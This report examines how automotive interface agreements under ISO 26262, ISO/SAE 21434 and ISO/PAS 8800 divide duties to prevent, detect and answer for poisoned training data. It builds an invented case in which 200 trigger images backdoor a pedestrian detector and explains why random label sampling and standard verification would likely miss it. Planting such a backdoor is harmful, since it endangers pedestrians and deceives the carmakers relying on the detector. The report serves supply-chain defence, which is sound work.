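# Who answers for poisoned training data and models in the vehicle supply chain: interface agreements under ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434

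## Who builds a learned vehicle component, and what is an interface agreement?

Many new cars have a forward-facing camera and software that finds pedestrians, other vehicles and traffic signs in its images. Automatic emergency braking and similar driver-assistance features depend on that software. Programmers train it on example images instead of writing rules for what a pedestrian looks like. The software is a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values, and training changes those values until the program's answers match the labels people have given the images. The behaviour of such a learned component depends on its training data as well as its code, so a person who can change the data can change what the car does.

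Carmakers rarely make a learned component alone. They buy it through a chain of suppliers. Two international standards, ISO 26262 on safety and ISO/SAE 21434 on cybersecurity, require customers and suppliers who share development work to agree who does which part. The document recording this is called a development interface agreement (DIA) under ISO 26262 and a cybersecurity interface agreement (CIA) under ISO/SAE 21434.

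### From road footage to a camera unit

The car industry classifies companies by who they sell to. *RE for AI in Practice* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual definitions. The carmaker, called the OEM (original equipment manufacturer) in standards and contracts, produces the complete vehicle. A tier-one supplier delivers key systems, such as perception sensors, directly to the carmaker. A tier-two supplier sells components, including embedded software, to the tier-one supplier.

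One supplier's components can end up in many brands of vehicle. Mobileye, an Israeli company, makes chips and software for driver-assistance cameras, and its customers include tier-one suppliers. According to its *Annual Report on Form 10-K* for 2024, Mobileye works with more than 50 carmakers and has chips in over 200 million vehicles. A flaw in the training data for such a widely sold component could affect many carmakers at once.

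Building a pedestrian detector starts with a description of the data it needs. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025), a paper by engineers at the chipmaker Qualcomm, lists typical entries: a minimum number of distinct objects, whether labels record that an object is partly hidden, and which countries, weather, lighting and road types the footage should cover. The carmaker may contribute little to this description. For *Automotive Perception Software Development*, Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues (2023) interviewed 19 people from three carmakers, one supplier and one annotation company in the Swedish car industry. One engineer on the supplier side said that customers tend to send very abstract demands, such as "that I should never miss a single pedestrian, ever", which the engineer then has to break down into something feasible for each component.

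Vehicles with cameras then record the road. A data vendor may collect these recordings; one of Heyn and colleagues' interviewees described a third-party company that does the driving and hands over the recordings. Software picks out the scenes worth keeping, and engineers split them into a training set that the network learns from and a test set that they later use to measure how well it learned.

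Annotators then label the data by drawing a box around each pedestrian and giving the box a class. Software now drafts many of the labels, as Abbaspour and colleagues describe, and people or other software check them for mistakes. Outside companies do more and more of this work, often for low pay. Practitioners told Saeeda and colleagues about teams that halved their manual review to save money, and about outsourcing that weakened oversight and led to expensive rework. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025), a second paper from the same round of interviews, quotes a researcher on what happens to a carmaker's requirements: "By the time they reach annotators, the instructions are incomplete or altered".

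The supplier can now train the network. It can start with a general vision network that a model provider has already trained on a large collection of images, then fine-tune it by continuing the training on its own road scenes. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a study of who takes part in AI supply chains, notes that some providers release complete models for public use while others restrict access. It also finds that companies in these chains often document or disclose little about what their products depend on. A supplier may therefore fine-tune a network without knowing much about the images it was first trained on.

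After training, the tier-one installs the detector in its camera unit, and the carmaker connects the unit to the rest of the vehicle. *Integration of Development Interface Agreement, Supplier Safety Assessment and Safety Management* (Frese, Hatebur and colleagues, 2018), a paper from Ford and the University of Duisburg-Essen, describes a typical driver-assistance system: sensors such as a camera and a radar, a processing unit, and the brake and engine that carry out the processing unit's commands. Several suppliers build these parts, and the carmaker is responsible for the overall system.

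Development continues after release. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a loop, the "data flywheel", in which engineers collect cases that the detector got wrong, send them back for labelling, retrain the network and deploy it again. A supplier whose data was clean at launch can therefore still take in bad data a year later.

Carmakers have long bought brakes and control units through a chain like this, but they have much less experience of buying data. Heyn and colleagues concluded that carmakers could not yet routinely work with data companies as they do with parts suppliers, and that the industry had no common way to specify data or labels. Their interviews took place in one country from December 2021 to April 2022. Saeeda and colleagues interviewed people for both their papers in 2024 and 2025, in the UK and two other European countries, and some interviewees still complained that every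 company follows its own labelling guideline.

### Poisoning and ordinary mistakes

Poisoning is a deliberate change to training data, labels or a model during development so that the finished model misbehaves. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines it broadly as an adversarial attack during the training stage, and lists the data, the labels and the model among the things an attacker might control. Data vendors, annotation contractors and model providers routinely handle these things.

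Some poisoning makes a model worse at everything, and according to NIST, ordinary accuracy figures usually reveal it. A backdoor is harder to notice because the model behaves normally until a chosen pattern, the trigger, appears in the input and causes the error the attacker wanted. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025), guidance from Australia's cyber-security agency, warns that the size and complexity of datasets make poisoning hard to detect, especially when someone has tampered with the data at its source. It cites 2025 research in which about a quarter of organisations had been victims of data poisoning. That figure covers organisations in general, not car suppliers specifically, but it suggests that poisoning also happens outside research settings.

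Many bad labels are accidental. Saeeda and colleagues sorted accidental annotation errors into 18 types, including wrong classes, badly drawn boxes, missing rare cases and disagreement between annotators. One team had used a list of object classes from the United States that had no entry for trams. The Australian Signals Directorate also covers low-quality data under a separate heading and describes it as "not an intentional attack".

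Poisoning differs from these errors in intent, which can't be seen in an image file. A perception expert at an annotation company told Saeeda and colleagues about systematic mislabelling of particular subsets, such as red cars, and suggested that supervisors might have interpreted the rules differently. A detector trained on such labels could fail whenever a red car appeared, much like a detector with a backdoor. An engineer who finds a cluster of unmarked pedestrians in a dataset may be unable to tell whether the subcontractor was careless or hostile.

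### An invented example

The following case is invented. A carmaker buys a camera unit from a tier-one supplier. The tier-one takes a pretrained network from a model provider and adapts it with 1,000,000 road images from a data vendor. It hires an annotation contractor to label the images, and the contractor passes the work to a subcontractor. Of the images, 200 contain a trigger, a small printed pattern. The finished detector finds pedestrians reliably but misses a pedestrian when the pattern appears next to them.

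| Company in the invented example | What it contributes | Its direct customer |
|---|---|---|
| Carmaker | The function it wants, the complete vehicle, the decision to sell | Vehicle buyers |
| Tier-one supplier | The adapted detector and the camera unit | Carmaker |
| Model provider | The pretrained network | Tier-one supplier |
| Data vendor | 1,000,000 road images | Tier-one supplier |
| Annotation contractor | Labels for those images | Tier-one supplier |
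| Subcontractor | The labelling work itself | Annotation contractor |

Producing the camera unit involves five customer–supplier relationships, and the carmaker is a party to only one of them. The carmaker may not know the subcontractor exists.

Two hundred images in a million is 0.02 per cent. A NIST presentation by Vassilev puts the share of data that can induce failures at about 0.001 per cent, which would be ten images in this dataset. That figure is for generative AI, so it does not carry over directly to a pedestrian detector, but it does make a count of 200 seem more plausible.

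### Two standards, two agreements

ISO 26262 (*Road vehicles — Functional safety*, 2018) covers functional safety, meaning protection against hazards that arise when a vehicle's electrical or electronic systems malfunction. It addresses both systematic failures, such as a design mistake that every copy of a product shares, and random hardware failures. Engineers rate the hazards on a scale of Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASILs) from A to D, and the rating determines which of the standard's requirements apply.

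When several companies develop one system, none of them can show on its own that the system is safe. ISO 26262 therefore makes customer and supplier jointly responsible for meeting its requirements, and the development interface agreement (DIA) describes the role of each. The rule applies at every level of the supply chain, including subcontracts. It does not cover purchases that place no responsibility for safety on the supplier. It also does not cover off-the-shelf software components that have passed the standard's qualification procedure or were developed out of context. An out-of-context component is one that its maker developed on assumptions about later use, before there was a particular customer or vehicle. It is not obvious where a pretrained network or a large set of labelled photographs fits among these categories.

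Under ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), engineers work out what an attacker might do to a vehicle's electronics and what damage could follow, and they manage that risk from the first concept until the vehicle is decommissioned. Not every security activity applies to every company in a project, so the partners must agree on who performs each applicable activity. They record that split in a cybersecurity interface agreement (CIA). *Yours, Mine and Ours*, a blog post by the self-driving company Motional, explains that the standard requires such agreements between suppliers and their customers along the supply chain. The standard also uses the word "trigger" in an unrelated sense, to mean a criterion for deciding whether a piece of security information is relevant to a product.

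The backdoor in the invented example concerns both standards, because an attacker caused it and the car may fail to brake for a pedestrian as a result. The companies can largely decide for themselves how to share the resulting work. Frese and colleagues, who worked with the 2011 edition of ISO 26262, point out that the standard offers no fixed method for splitting technical responsibilities because it has to suit many kinds of project. Elektrobit's *The road to reliable collaboration*, a blog post from an automotive software supplier, recommends treating a development interface agreement (DIA) as a living document rather than a work contract, and acknowledges that it will always have gaps. Price and damages normally belong in the purchase contract.

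### Preventing, detecting and answering

Being responsible for the 200 images can mean having a duty to prevent, detect or answer for the poisoning. The duty to prevent means keeping poison out of the data, the labels and the model, for example by vetting annotators or limiting who can edit label files. The duty to detect means looking for poison that got in anyway, in the dataset or the finished detector. The duty to answer begins once the backdoor has been discovered or has hurt someone. It covers repair (stopping the harm and correcting the vehicles) and payment to those who bore the loss.

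Hopkins and colleagues make similar distinctions for AI supply chains in general, between prevention, recourse (halting the harm), repair (correcting it) and reparation (compensating for it). For a car, a single campaign of recalls or software updates often both halts and corrects a fault, so both fit under repair. Their scheme has no separate category for detection, but backdoors require one because nobody can halt or correct a fault that stays hidden until the trigger appears.

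These duties can easily fall to different companies. In the invented example, the subcontractor works on the labels and could guard them at little cost, but never sees the finished detector. The tier-one has the detector and the images and can test both, but may know nothing about the people who drew the boxes. The carmaker is furthest from the data, yet its name is on the vehicle. One of Heyn and colleagues' interviewees, thinking of possible litigation, said that a company must be able to prove due diligence: "it's not good enough to just believe what our supplier says".

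An agreement can also assign detection to a company that has no access to the training data, or leave out the one company that could have prevented the poisoning. Hopkins and colleagues connect AI supply chains with the problem of "many hands", an older worry about computerised societies. When many parties contribute to a system, each can pass the blame to another until no one is held responsible.

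## What must customer and supplier agree under ISO 26262?

ISO 26262 deals with shared development in Part 8, clause 5, "Interfaces within distributed developments". The clause covers a project from supplier selection through planning, execution and assessment to the vehicle's time on the road. The development interface agreement (DIA) is part of the planning step.

ISO sells the standard, and the free preview of Part 8 ends partway through the rules on choosing a supplier, so readers who haven't bought it must rely on practitioners for the later steps. *Development Interface Agreement* (Applied FuSa, 2025), a podcast episode on functional safety, quotes all eleven items that a DIA must contain. *DIA und die Schnittstelle zwischen OEM und Lieferant* (Gerstmayr, 2014), presented at a conference in Vienna, covers the remaining steps using the 2011 edition.

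### From choosing a supplier to assessing its work

The customer first evaluates whether the supplier can develop something of comparable complexity and ASIL. ISO's examples of suitable evidence are a quality management system, past performance, a statement about functional safety in the supplier's tender, earlier safety assessments, and recommendations from the carmaker's own departments. This evidence suits a brake supplier well, but a tier-one choosing an annotation contractor could collect all of it without asking who the annotators are or who can edit the label files.

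According to Gerstmayr, the customer's request for quotation must include a formal request for the supplier to comply with ISO 26262. It must also describe the component and include the relevant safety goals or requirements, with any ASILs already available.

Customer and supplier then write the DIA. Applied FuSa recommends starting it during the offer phase and finishing it by the project kick-off.

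During the work, the partners report to each other and manage changes. ISO includes a sample agreement in an annex. In Gerstmayr's extracts from it, a hardware supplier sends the customer questions, technological limits and change requests while the customer designs the system. A new batch of images or a new labelling subcontractor could go through the same procedure if the partners have agreed to treat it as a change.

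In a functional safety assessment, assessors then judge whether the supplier's part is safe enough. In the process Frese and colleagues describe, the carmaker appoints a team, the supplier gives the team access to its information and tools, and the team recommends acceptance, conditional acceptance or rejection. Frese and colleagues advise looking at engineering documents rather than presentations, with spot checks at the more detailed levels. According to Gerstmayr, the customer carried out the assessment for parts rated ASIL C or D under the 2011 edition. Applied FuSa points to a note in the 2018 edition that the customer need not do it, so the supplier can assess its own work or hire an outside firm. A carmaker that leaves the assessment to the supplier may never look at the evidence about the data.

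Clause 5 ends with an agreement on production, operation, service and decommissioning. Gerstmayr recommended recording such arrangements in the DIA too. They matter for a detector that the supplier keeps retraining, because new data still arrives after the development project formally ends.

### The eleven items in a DIA

None of the eleven items mentions training data, but several are broad enough to include duties about it. The right-hand column of this table lists possible ways to use the items, though ISO 26262 does not prescribe these uses.

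| | What the DIA must contain | Possible use for training data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The names of both safety managers | Someone to notify about a suspect dataset |
| 2 | Joint tailoring: which safety activities the project omits or adapts | Adapting activities to a learned component |
| 3 | The safety activities each party will perform | Vetting annotators, checking labels |
| 4 | The information and work products to share, including distribution and reviews | Origin of images, names of subcontractors, history of label changes |
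| 5 | Each party's responsibility for each activity | One accountable company for each data check |
| 6 | Target values for hardware failure metrics | None |
| 7 | The processes, methods and tools the parties need for working together | Secure transfer of images and labels |
| 8 | Which party performs the safety validation | Who tests the detector in the vehicle |
| 9 | The safety assessment activities for the supplier's work | Whether the assessor examines the dataset |
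| 10 | The planning of the supplier's assessment report | When the customer sees findings about data |
| 11 | Permission for the customer's auditor to audit at the supplier's premises | A visit to the labelling site |

Items 3 and 5 are the most direct way to assign work. Applied FuSa explains that the activities in item 3 can include tasks that ISO 26262 does not mention. A tier-one and an annotation contractor could therefore specify that a second annotator will relabel a sample of the images. They could then record who does the relabelling and who answers for it in a responsibility matrix (RASIC), a table that marks each party as responsible, accountable, supporting, informed or consulted. ISO offers these categories as examples, and the parties can choose others.

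Item 4 covers information as well as work products, which are the documents and other results that the standard requires as evidence. The agreement can therefore include a record of where each image came from, even if no standard work product includes one. The parties also agree on the form of the exchange. Applied FuSa lists the usual options: the original file, a summary, a presentation or online review, or no exchange at all. An annotation contractor that wants to protect its methods may offer only a summary, which doesn't let the customer find an altered label.

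Under item 7, the parties could specify how companies send each other label files. They might require a checksum, a short code computed from a file, which will almost certainly no longer match if anyone alters the file in transit. A checksum would not reveal a false label that an annotator saved before the file was sent.

Of the eleven items, only the audit in item 11 puts the customer's representative inside the supplier's building. The right to audit covers only the customer's direct supplier. In the invented example, the carmaker could send an auditor to the tier-one, and the tier-one could send one to the annotation contractor, but nobody could audit the subcontractor's office unless the contractor had secured the same right there. According to Applied FuSa, one DIA can also cover several suppliers and the division of work among them, although the standard refers to a customer and a supplier.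 The carmaker, the tier-one and both labelling companies could therefore sign the same audit clause.

### Why a table of documents falls short

Many companies write a much less detailed DIA than this. According to Applied FuSa, it is often just a table with a row for each ISO 26262 work product and columns showing who produces it and how the parties exchange it. Such a table satisfies items 2, 8, 9, 10 and 11, and a cover page usually names the safety managers. The table leaves out item 7 and satisfies items 3 to 6 only in part or not at all. It names each document but not the activities behind it, for which several companies may be responsible, and it omits information that isn't a work product. For hardware, it usually shows who does the failure analysis but not the target values.

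Applied FuSa's account is based on experience, not a count of agreements, but Frese and colleagues' account from Ford is consistent with it. They describe the DIA as settling who is responsible for each document, when and how it is handed over, and how closely the other party reviews it. Their suggested improvements, such as delivery dates and required levels of maturity, also concern documents.

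This habit removes most of the items that are useful for training data. A duty to guard or check the data would naturally go under activities, shared information, responsibility for each activity, or tools. The right to audit remains, but an auditor with only a list of documents has no agreed data checks to audit against.

Applied FuSa proposes covering the missing activities by having the DIA refer to a fixed version of each company's own development process instead of copying it. That works if the process covers data, but a process written for conventional software may not cover who labels the images.

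### Do the routes for ready-made parts fit data and models?

ISO exempts from the DIA requirement only off-the-shelf hardware and software that was not built to order to fulfil specific safety requirements, such as communication stacks, operating systems and software libraries. A tier-one can therefore avoid a DIA with its data vendor or model provider only if what it buys meets that condition.

One exemption covers out-of-context components, provided the maker's assumptions hold in the real application. A pretrained network could qualify if its provider had developed it this way under ISO 26262, as a specialist in driver assistance might. The provider of a general vision network that anyone can download is unlikely to have done so. Fine-tuning need not rule out the exemption, because ISO allows project-specific modifications that the part's specification covers, but the specification would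 have to cover retraining. It would also be hard to validate an assumption that nobody had tampered with the original training images, since the buyer may not have them.

The out-of-context route does not fit a dataset, which is neither hardware nor software in this sense, or a labelling service, which is work that people do. A data vendor could still borrow the idea by stating which cameras, countries and uses its images are suitable for.

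Qualification is the exemption for existing software components. Under clause 12 of Part 8, someone specifies what the qualification must cover and then verifies the result. Of the three purchases, only a pretrained network could plausibly count as a software component, but it is hard to treat like an ordinary library. Engineers can specify what a sorting function should return for every list, but they can't do the same for a network and every possible photograph of a pedestrian. They therefore test the network on a sample, and a backdoored network passes if the sample lacks the trigger. Fine-tuning also changes the network's parameters, so evidence about the downloaded version no longer applies to the version in the car.

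Clause 11 concerns confidence in software tools, the programs that engineers use to make or check a product. It has a scale of Tool Confidence Levels and several ways to build confidence, including experience from earlier use, evaluation of how the tool was developed, and validation of the tool itself. The clause fits labelling software well, since a program that saves boxes in the wrong place puts errors into the training data, but it does not fit the annotators who use the program. A pretrained network is a tool when it drafts labels for people to correct and part of the product when it runs in the camera, and the same downloaded network could do both in one project.

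Two other routes exist for pre-existing software. Part 8 has a clause on "proven in use" arguments, which draw on field data. A backdoored network could accumulate years of clean field data because nobody had yet shown it the trigger. *AUE/32/1*, a committee page from the British standards body BSI, also lists ISO/PAS 8926:2024 on pre-existing software architectural elements. That title might cover a network, but it would not cover images and labels.

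| Purchase | Out-of-context part | Qualified software component | Software tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | No | No | No |
| Labelling service | No | No | Only its software |
| Pretrained network | If developed that way | Possibly, before fine-tuning | If it drafts labels |

A dataset may not need a DIA. Clause 5 applies to items and elements, meaning vehicle systems and their parts, and a set of images does not clearly fit either category. The exemption for purchases without safety responsibility, which ISO states in a note, may also apply. A tier-one that buys a million images under an ordinary purchase contract can argue on both grounds that it needs no DIA with the data vendor.

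A cautious tier-one could still give the annotation contractor specific safety activities and sign a DIA with it. The clause also covers subcontractors, labels plainly affect whether the detector is safe, and ISO treats its notes as guidance, not requirements. But the choice is largely the tier-one's, since it decides how much responsibility to write into the purchase.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

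The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 was not written with training data in mind. In 2024, ISO published *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800), a Publicly Available Specification that adapts and extends ISO 26262 for components that use AI. It does the same for ISO 21448, a standard on hazards from systems that work as designed but do not perform well enough.

ISO/PAS 8800's largest addition for data is a dataset life cycle, and Hawkins (2025) lists its requirements in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*. Developers must define how they gather, create, analyse, verify, validate, manage and maintain their datasets. They must carry out a dataset safety analysis, which looks for shortcomings in the data, their root causes, and how they could lead to a breach of a safety requirement. They must then write dataset requirements with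 countermeasures, and keep each one traceable to the safety requirement it serves.

This work produces a definition of the life cycle, results from its phases, the safety analyses, and a specification of the dataset requirements. A carmaker and a tier-one that write their DIA as a table could add each of these as a row. That would be enough to make someone responsible for the dataset, but not necessarily for looking for an attacker.

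Hawkins's worked example is a traffic-sign detector for British roads, trained on about 52,000 images from Germany. The developers remove signs that do not exist in Britain, train the labelling staff, and check a random sample of the bounding boxes. These precautions are sensible against mistakes but weaker against a small amount of poison. In the invented example, with 200 poisoned images in a million, a random sample of 1,000 images would miss all of them about 82 per cent of the time. A reviewer who found one would still have to notice something wrong with it.

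The example also reuses the weights, a network's adjustable values, from a perception system for an autonomous truck. Hawkins justifies this on the grounds that the two vehicles meet similar driving scenes, so training goes faster without compromising the safety requirements. This argument is about performance, and it would hold equally well if the truck's network contained a hidden backdoor. A draft from ISO (2024) covers this kind of reuse, called transfer learning, only in an informative annex, which gives guidance rather than requirements.

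ISO/PAS 8800 comes closest to addressing backdoors in its verification rules. Besides showing that the AI system meets its safety requirements, developers must provide evidence for "confidence in the absence of unintended functionality and properties". A backdoor is unintended functionality from the carmaker's point of view, but evidence of its absence is hard to produce. Hawkins's detector has to recognise stop signs within 80 metres in 95 per cent of frames, and the verification images include fog, poor light and partly hidden signs. People who took no part in development assemble the images, which helps guard against a developer's blind spots. But a detector that ignores stop signs bearing one particular sticker could still pass, because nobody would know to include that sticker in the images.

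A separate clause covers confidence in AI development frameworks (the software engineers use to build and train networks) and other tools for model development. It extends the reasoning behind clause 11 of ISO 26262 to machine learning. A tier-one could use it to ask questions about its training software, but the clause does not make a dataset count as a tool.

ISO includes interactions with AI outside the vehicle in the document's scope but excludes the development of that AI, although developers can use the document as a reference where nothing more specific exists. The document also gives no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI methods, such as a neural network that drafts labels and can put the same error into thousands of images. It does not cover particular methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail. ISO explains that AI has too many applications, and changes too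 fast, for detailed requirements, and asks each project to build its own argument that its system is safe.

The contents pages of ISO/PAS 8800 have no heading on suppliers, distributed development, poisoning or malicious data. The free preview stops after the introduction, so a passage under another heading may still deal with them. The requirements that Hawkins lists concern insufficiencies in the data and their root causes. A team could name a hostile annotator as a root cause, but it could also complete a dataset safety analysis by considering only missing weather conditions and careless labels. Attacks are mainly covered by ISO/SAE 21434 and its cybersecurity interface agreement (CIA). Because ISO/PAS 8800 builds on ISO 26262, the development interface agreement (DIA) remains the natural place to decide which company does the dataset work.

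### The third edition

ISO is preparing a third edition of ISO 26262. On 14 October 2026 it opened a 12-week ballot on the draft of Part 8, so the ballot should close in early January 2027. BSI lists Parts 7, 8 and 9 as open for public comment from the same day.

Estimates of the third edition's publication date differ. Omnex's *Automotive Standards Update*, a consultancy's blog post, gives the second quarter of 2028. Its timetable put the current ballot stage in late 2027, about a year after Part 8 reached it, so either the parts are moving at different speeds or the timetable is out of date. UL Solutions' *ISO 26262第三版值得期待的新内容* (2024), a post in Chinese from a safety testing company, expected publication in 2027. Either year is possible, but 2028 seems safer to plan for.

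UL Solutions also described what was planned for machine learning in the new edition as of January 2024, early in the work. The edition would adapt Part 6 (software), extend an annex on configuration to cover machine learning, and add guidance on handling training data, all in line with ISO/PAS 8800. Omnex still lists the validation of machine learning, including training data, among the gaps for the committees to close.

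The published scope of the Part 8 draft lists the same supporting processes as the 2018 edition, including interfaces within distributed developments, and does not include datasets. New guidance on training data therefore looks more likely to appear in the software part than in the clause on suppliers. If so, a tier-one supplier could learn from the new edition how to handle its training data, but might still have to negotiate with its data vendor over who is to do it.

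ISO has also marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision, and on 7 October 2026 it registered two projects for a full ISO 8800 series. Part 1 will define vocabulary and concepts, and Part 2 will set general requirements for AI safety. Both drafts cover unsafe vehicle behaviour "due to AI errors". ISO intends to leave the detailed requirements for machine learning to later parts.

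## What must customer and supplier agree under ISO/SAE 21434?

An attacker planted the 200 images in the invented example, so the security standard, ISO/SAE 21434, is the natural place to look for duties about them. Its clause 7, "Distributed cybersecurity activities", follows much the same order as the supplier clause of ISO 26262. The customer judges a candidate supplier, sends a request for quotation, and then uses a cybersecurity interface agreement (CIA) to divide the work with the supplier.

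The standard is voluntary, but carmakers have good reason to follow it. Under UN Regulation 155, they need a certified cybersecurity management system to get type approval, the official permission to sell a vehicle model. VDA's *Automotive Cyber Security* (2022), a model agreement from the German automotive industry association, describes ISO/SAE 21434 as a building block for that certification.

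### Judging a supplier and asking for a price

A customer needs to know whether a candidate supplier can do the security work. *Supply Chain Strategies*, a page from the vehicle-security company Upstream, describes a "record of capability" that a supplier can offer as evidence. The record covers how the supplier manages vehicle security and information security in general.

Certificates can form part of that evidence. In November 2026, the certification company DQS (2026) announced that Samsung Display had gained an ISO/SAE 21434 certificate and an industry label for vehicle cybersecurity. DQS calls this independent evidence of Samsung Display's processes "within the assessed scope". A carmaker should check the scope of a similar certificate from a camera supplier, because it may not cover the people who label the images.

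Some customers send suppliers a questionnaire. Motional adapted its *AVCMDS* from a disclosure form for medical devices, removing the medical questions and adding some about autonomous vehicles. The original form covers auditing, remote access and authentication, among other topics. A tier-one could usefully ask an annotation contractor about all three, since they affect who can log in to the labelling system and whether it records their changes.

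The supplier with the best product may have weak security. Motional suggests that the customer can then offer guidance, recommend a third party to work with the supplier, or pay for the missing activities. A small labelling company might need this help.

In the request for quotation, the customer asks the supplier to follow ISO/SAE 21434, lists the responsibilities it expects the supplier to take on, and includes the relevant security goals or requirements. Under AVCDL's *Supply Chain Material*, part of a development process that Motional has published, both sides establish at this stage their responsibilities from the product's creation to its decommissioning.

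A carmaker that wants its tier-one supplier to look for tampered labels should ask before the two agree a price. Sii Poland's *The Cybersecurity Interface Agreement (CIA) and why you need one* (2026), advice from an engineering services company, points out that suppliers have to quote for many of the security activities and budget for outside costs such as penetration tests, in which testers imitate real attacks. Tasks discovered late cause overruns and delays.

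### The seven parts of a CIA

Motional lists seven things a CIA must include. The right-hand column of this table draws mainly on Sii Poland's advice about what to write under each.

| Required content | Typical entries |
|---|---|
| Contacts | Names on both sides, often with different people for incidents |
| Activities and responsibilities | A line for each activity, with a letter for each party's role |
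| Tailoring | Reasons for omitting an activity or doing it differently |
| Work products | Each document, its format and any review it needs |
| Information sharing | How much of each document to hand over, and who may read it |
| Milestones | The project stage by which each activity must be complete |
| Duration | How long the agreement applies, including the years after launch |

The list is shorter than the eleven items in a development interface agreement (DIA), and it does not include permission for the customer's auditor to visit the supplier. This omission matters for training data because a tier-one that wants to inspect a labelling office must negotiate that right separately or rely on the DIA, if it has one with the contractor.

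Sii Poland recommends a separate CIA for each customer-supplier pair, or at least a separate page for each pair within one document, because two companies are less likely to misunderstand each other than four. Applied FuSa's podcast, in contrast, allowed one DIA to cover several suppliers. With separate agreements, no single document shows the whole chain, so Sii Poland tells tier-ones to keep their agreements with the carmaker and with tier-twos consistent. It also warns that the carmaker will hold the tier-one accountable even for a tier-two's work.

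Reaching agreement often takes months, and Sii Poland recommends finishing before the threat analysis begins. Motional calls the document legally binding, but the companies can keep updating it, as Elektrobit advised for the DIA, if they agree on how to amend it. Sii Poland recommends reviewing it whenever the architecture or a supplier changes. A new labelling subcontractor would be a good reason for a review, provided the contractor tells the tier-one about it.

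### What does the letter A mean?

The parties usually record their roles in a responsibility matrix (RASIC). ISO/SAE use A for "accountable". VDA drops "consulted" from the matrix and uses A for the party that "approves the work product provided by the other party". Sii Poland keeps the word "accountable" but defines it as having the authority to approve an activity.

In ordinary English, someone who approves a test report has read and accepted it, while someone accountable for the testing has to answer for how well it was done. Suppose the matrix has an A for the carmaker beside the tier-one's test report, and a backdoor is later found. The tier-one could argue that the carmaker was accountable for the tests, and the carmaker could reply that it had only approved a document. The companies can avoid this dispute by printing their definitions under the matrix, as VDA does.

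VDA's matrix can also confuse new readers because it uses S in two ways. S stands for the supplier and C for the customer, but S is also the heading of the "supports" column. An S in that column means the supplier supports the customer.

Motional simplifies the matrix by recording only each party's highest level of involvement, so a company that is both supporting and informed appears as supporting. Usually one party is responsible for an activity. For example, the supplier alone carries out static analysis, which examines its software without running it. Both can be responsible, though, for teaching their own staff about the component.

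### How the VDA template divides the work

VDA has more than 675 member companies, including both carmakers and parts makers, so its members are on both sides of these agreements. Version 1.0 of its template, dated July 2022, has 42 rows, each for a work product the standard requires. Notes beside many of the rows explain what the carmaker and the tier-one do.

Much of the work depends on the threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). Engineers begin with damage scenarios, such as a car hitting a pedestrian. They identify the assets involved and which properties of each need protection, such as the detector's integrity. They then describe threats, rate the possible impact, trace the steps an attacker would take, judge how feasible those steps are, and decide how to treat each risk. From the TARA, they derive cybersecurity goals, which they turn into requirements for individual components.

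| Work | Division in the VDA template |
|---|---|
| TARA | The carmaker is responsible. The tier-one checks the result against a generic TARA of its own. |
| Goals and security concept | The carmaker sets them and breaks the concept down by component. The tier-one checks them in the same way. |
| Security specification | The tier-one writes it in response to the carmaker's requirements. VDA recommends sharing it so that both can approve it. |
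| Testing | The tier-one tests the component it delivers. The carmaker may pay suppliers for additional tests. |
| Validation | The carmaker confirms that the security goals are met and may run its own penetration test. |

In most of the notes, the tier-one uses its generic, out-of-context TARA only to check the carmaker's goals and requirements, but the row on risk treatment makes the tier-one responsible for a TARA of its component. Two companies using the template should agree on which they intend, because a company that only checks another's analysis may not look for threats that the analysis left out.

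This division suits attacks on a finished vehicle better than poisoning. The carmaker knows how the camera connects to the brakes, but it may know little about where the training images came from. If its TARA leaves out poisoning, no goal will cover poisoned data, and the tier-one will have no requirement to specify or test. The tier-one knows who supplies its data, but it will notice the omission only if its generic TARA covers the development of the detector as well as attacks on the finished camera unit.

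VDA's suggested tests have a similar emphasis. They include tests against requirements, penetration tests and fuzz testing, which sends unexpected data to the vehicle's interfaces. Fuzz testing can expose a camera unit that crashes on receiving a malformed message, but a backdoored detector returns normal-looking output that omits a pedestrian.

### What "short as deliverable and full at location" lets a customer see

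The template also specifies how the parties exchange each document. In 34 of the 42 rows, the rule is "short as deliverable and full at location", which means that the company that wrote the document sends a short version, and the other company can read the full text on the writer's premises.

The customer and supplier exchange only the CIA and the security specification in full. For three rows, including vulnerability analysis, the exchange rule mentions only a short version. The other three rows concern the monitoring of security information and have no exchange rule.

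One example is the cybersecurity case, the structured argument that the remaining risks are not unreasonable. According to VDA, its short version summarises the evidence that the supplier has taken suitable measures and the reason for its risk rating. The carmaker therefore has the supplier's conclusion on file, while the supplier keeps the full argument.

This is a reasonable compromise for a supplier with trade secrets, and it partly makes up for the missing right to audit, since someone from the carmaker can visit and read the work products. But training images and the history of label changes are not work products, so a carmaker's engineer who visits the tier-one to read a test report has no right under the rule to see them.

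The restriction becomes tighter further down the chain. Suppose the tier-one and the annotation contractor also use VDA's rule. The tier-one receives short versions of the contractor's documents and reads the full versions at the contractor's office. When the carmaker visits the tier-one, it can find only the short versions there.

Other templates allow more choice. Sii Poland recommends two separate settings for each document. One determines whether the recipient gets the whole document, an extract, a review on site or nothing. The other determines who may read it, from only the company that wrote it to the general public. One of the middle levels allows sharing with third parties, which the tier-one would need before it could show the contractor's records to the carmaker. Motional's template also sets a confidentiality level for each work product, and adds a free-text section for what the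 two companies discussed. That section would be a convenient place to note, for example, that the contractor had agreed to name its subcontractors but not its individual annotators.

### Where training data could fit

No row in the VDA template mentions training data, labels or model weights. VDA says its product development part is meant to help the companies communicate and deliberately leaves out detailed technical requirements. A tier-one and a carmaker could therefore use the template as intended and never discuss poisoning.

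The nearest entry is a note on test reports that mentions a bill of materials, a list of the hardware and software parts in a product. A careful supplier could include the pretrained network and its version, but such a list does not normally record which images a network was trained on. Another row lists evidence of tool management, which could cover labelling software.

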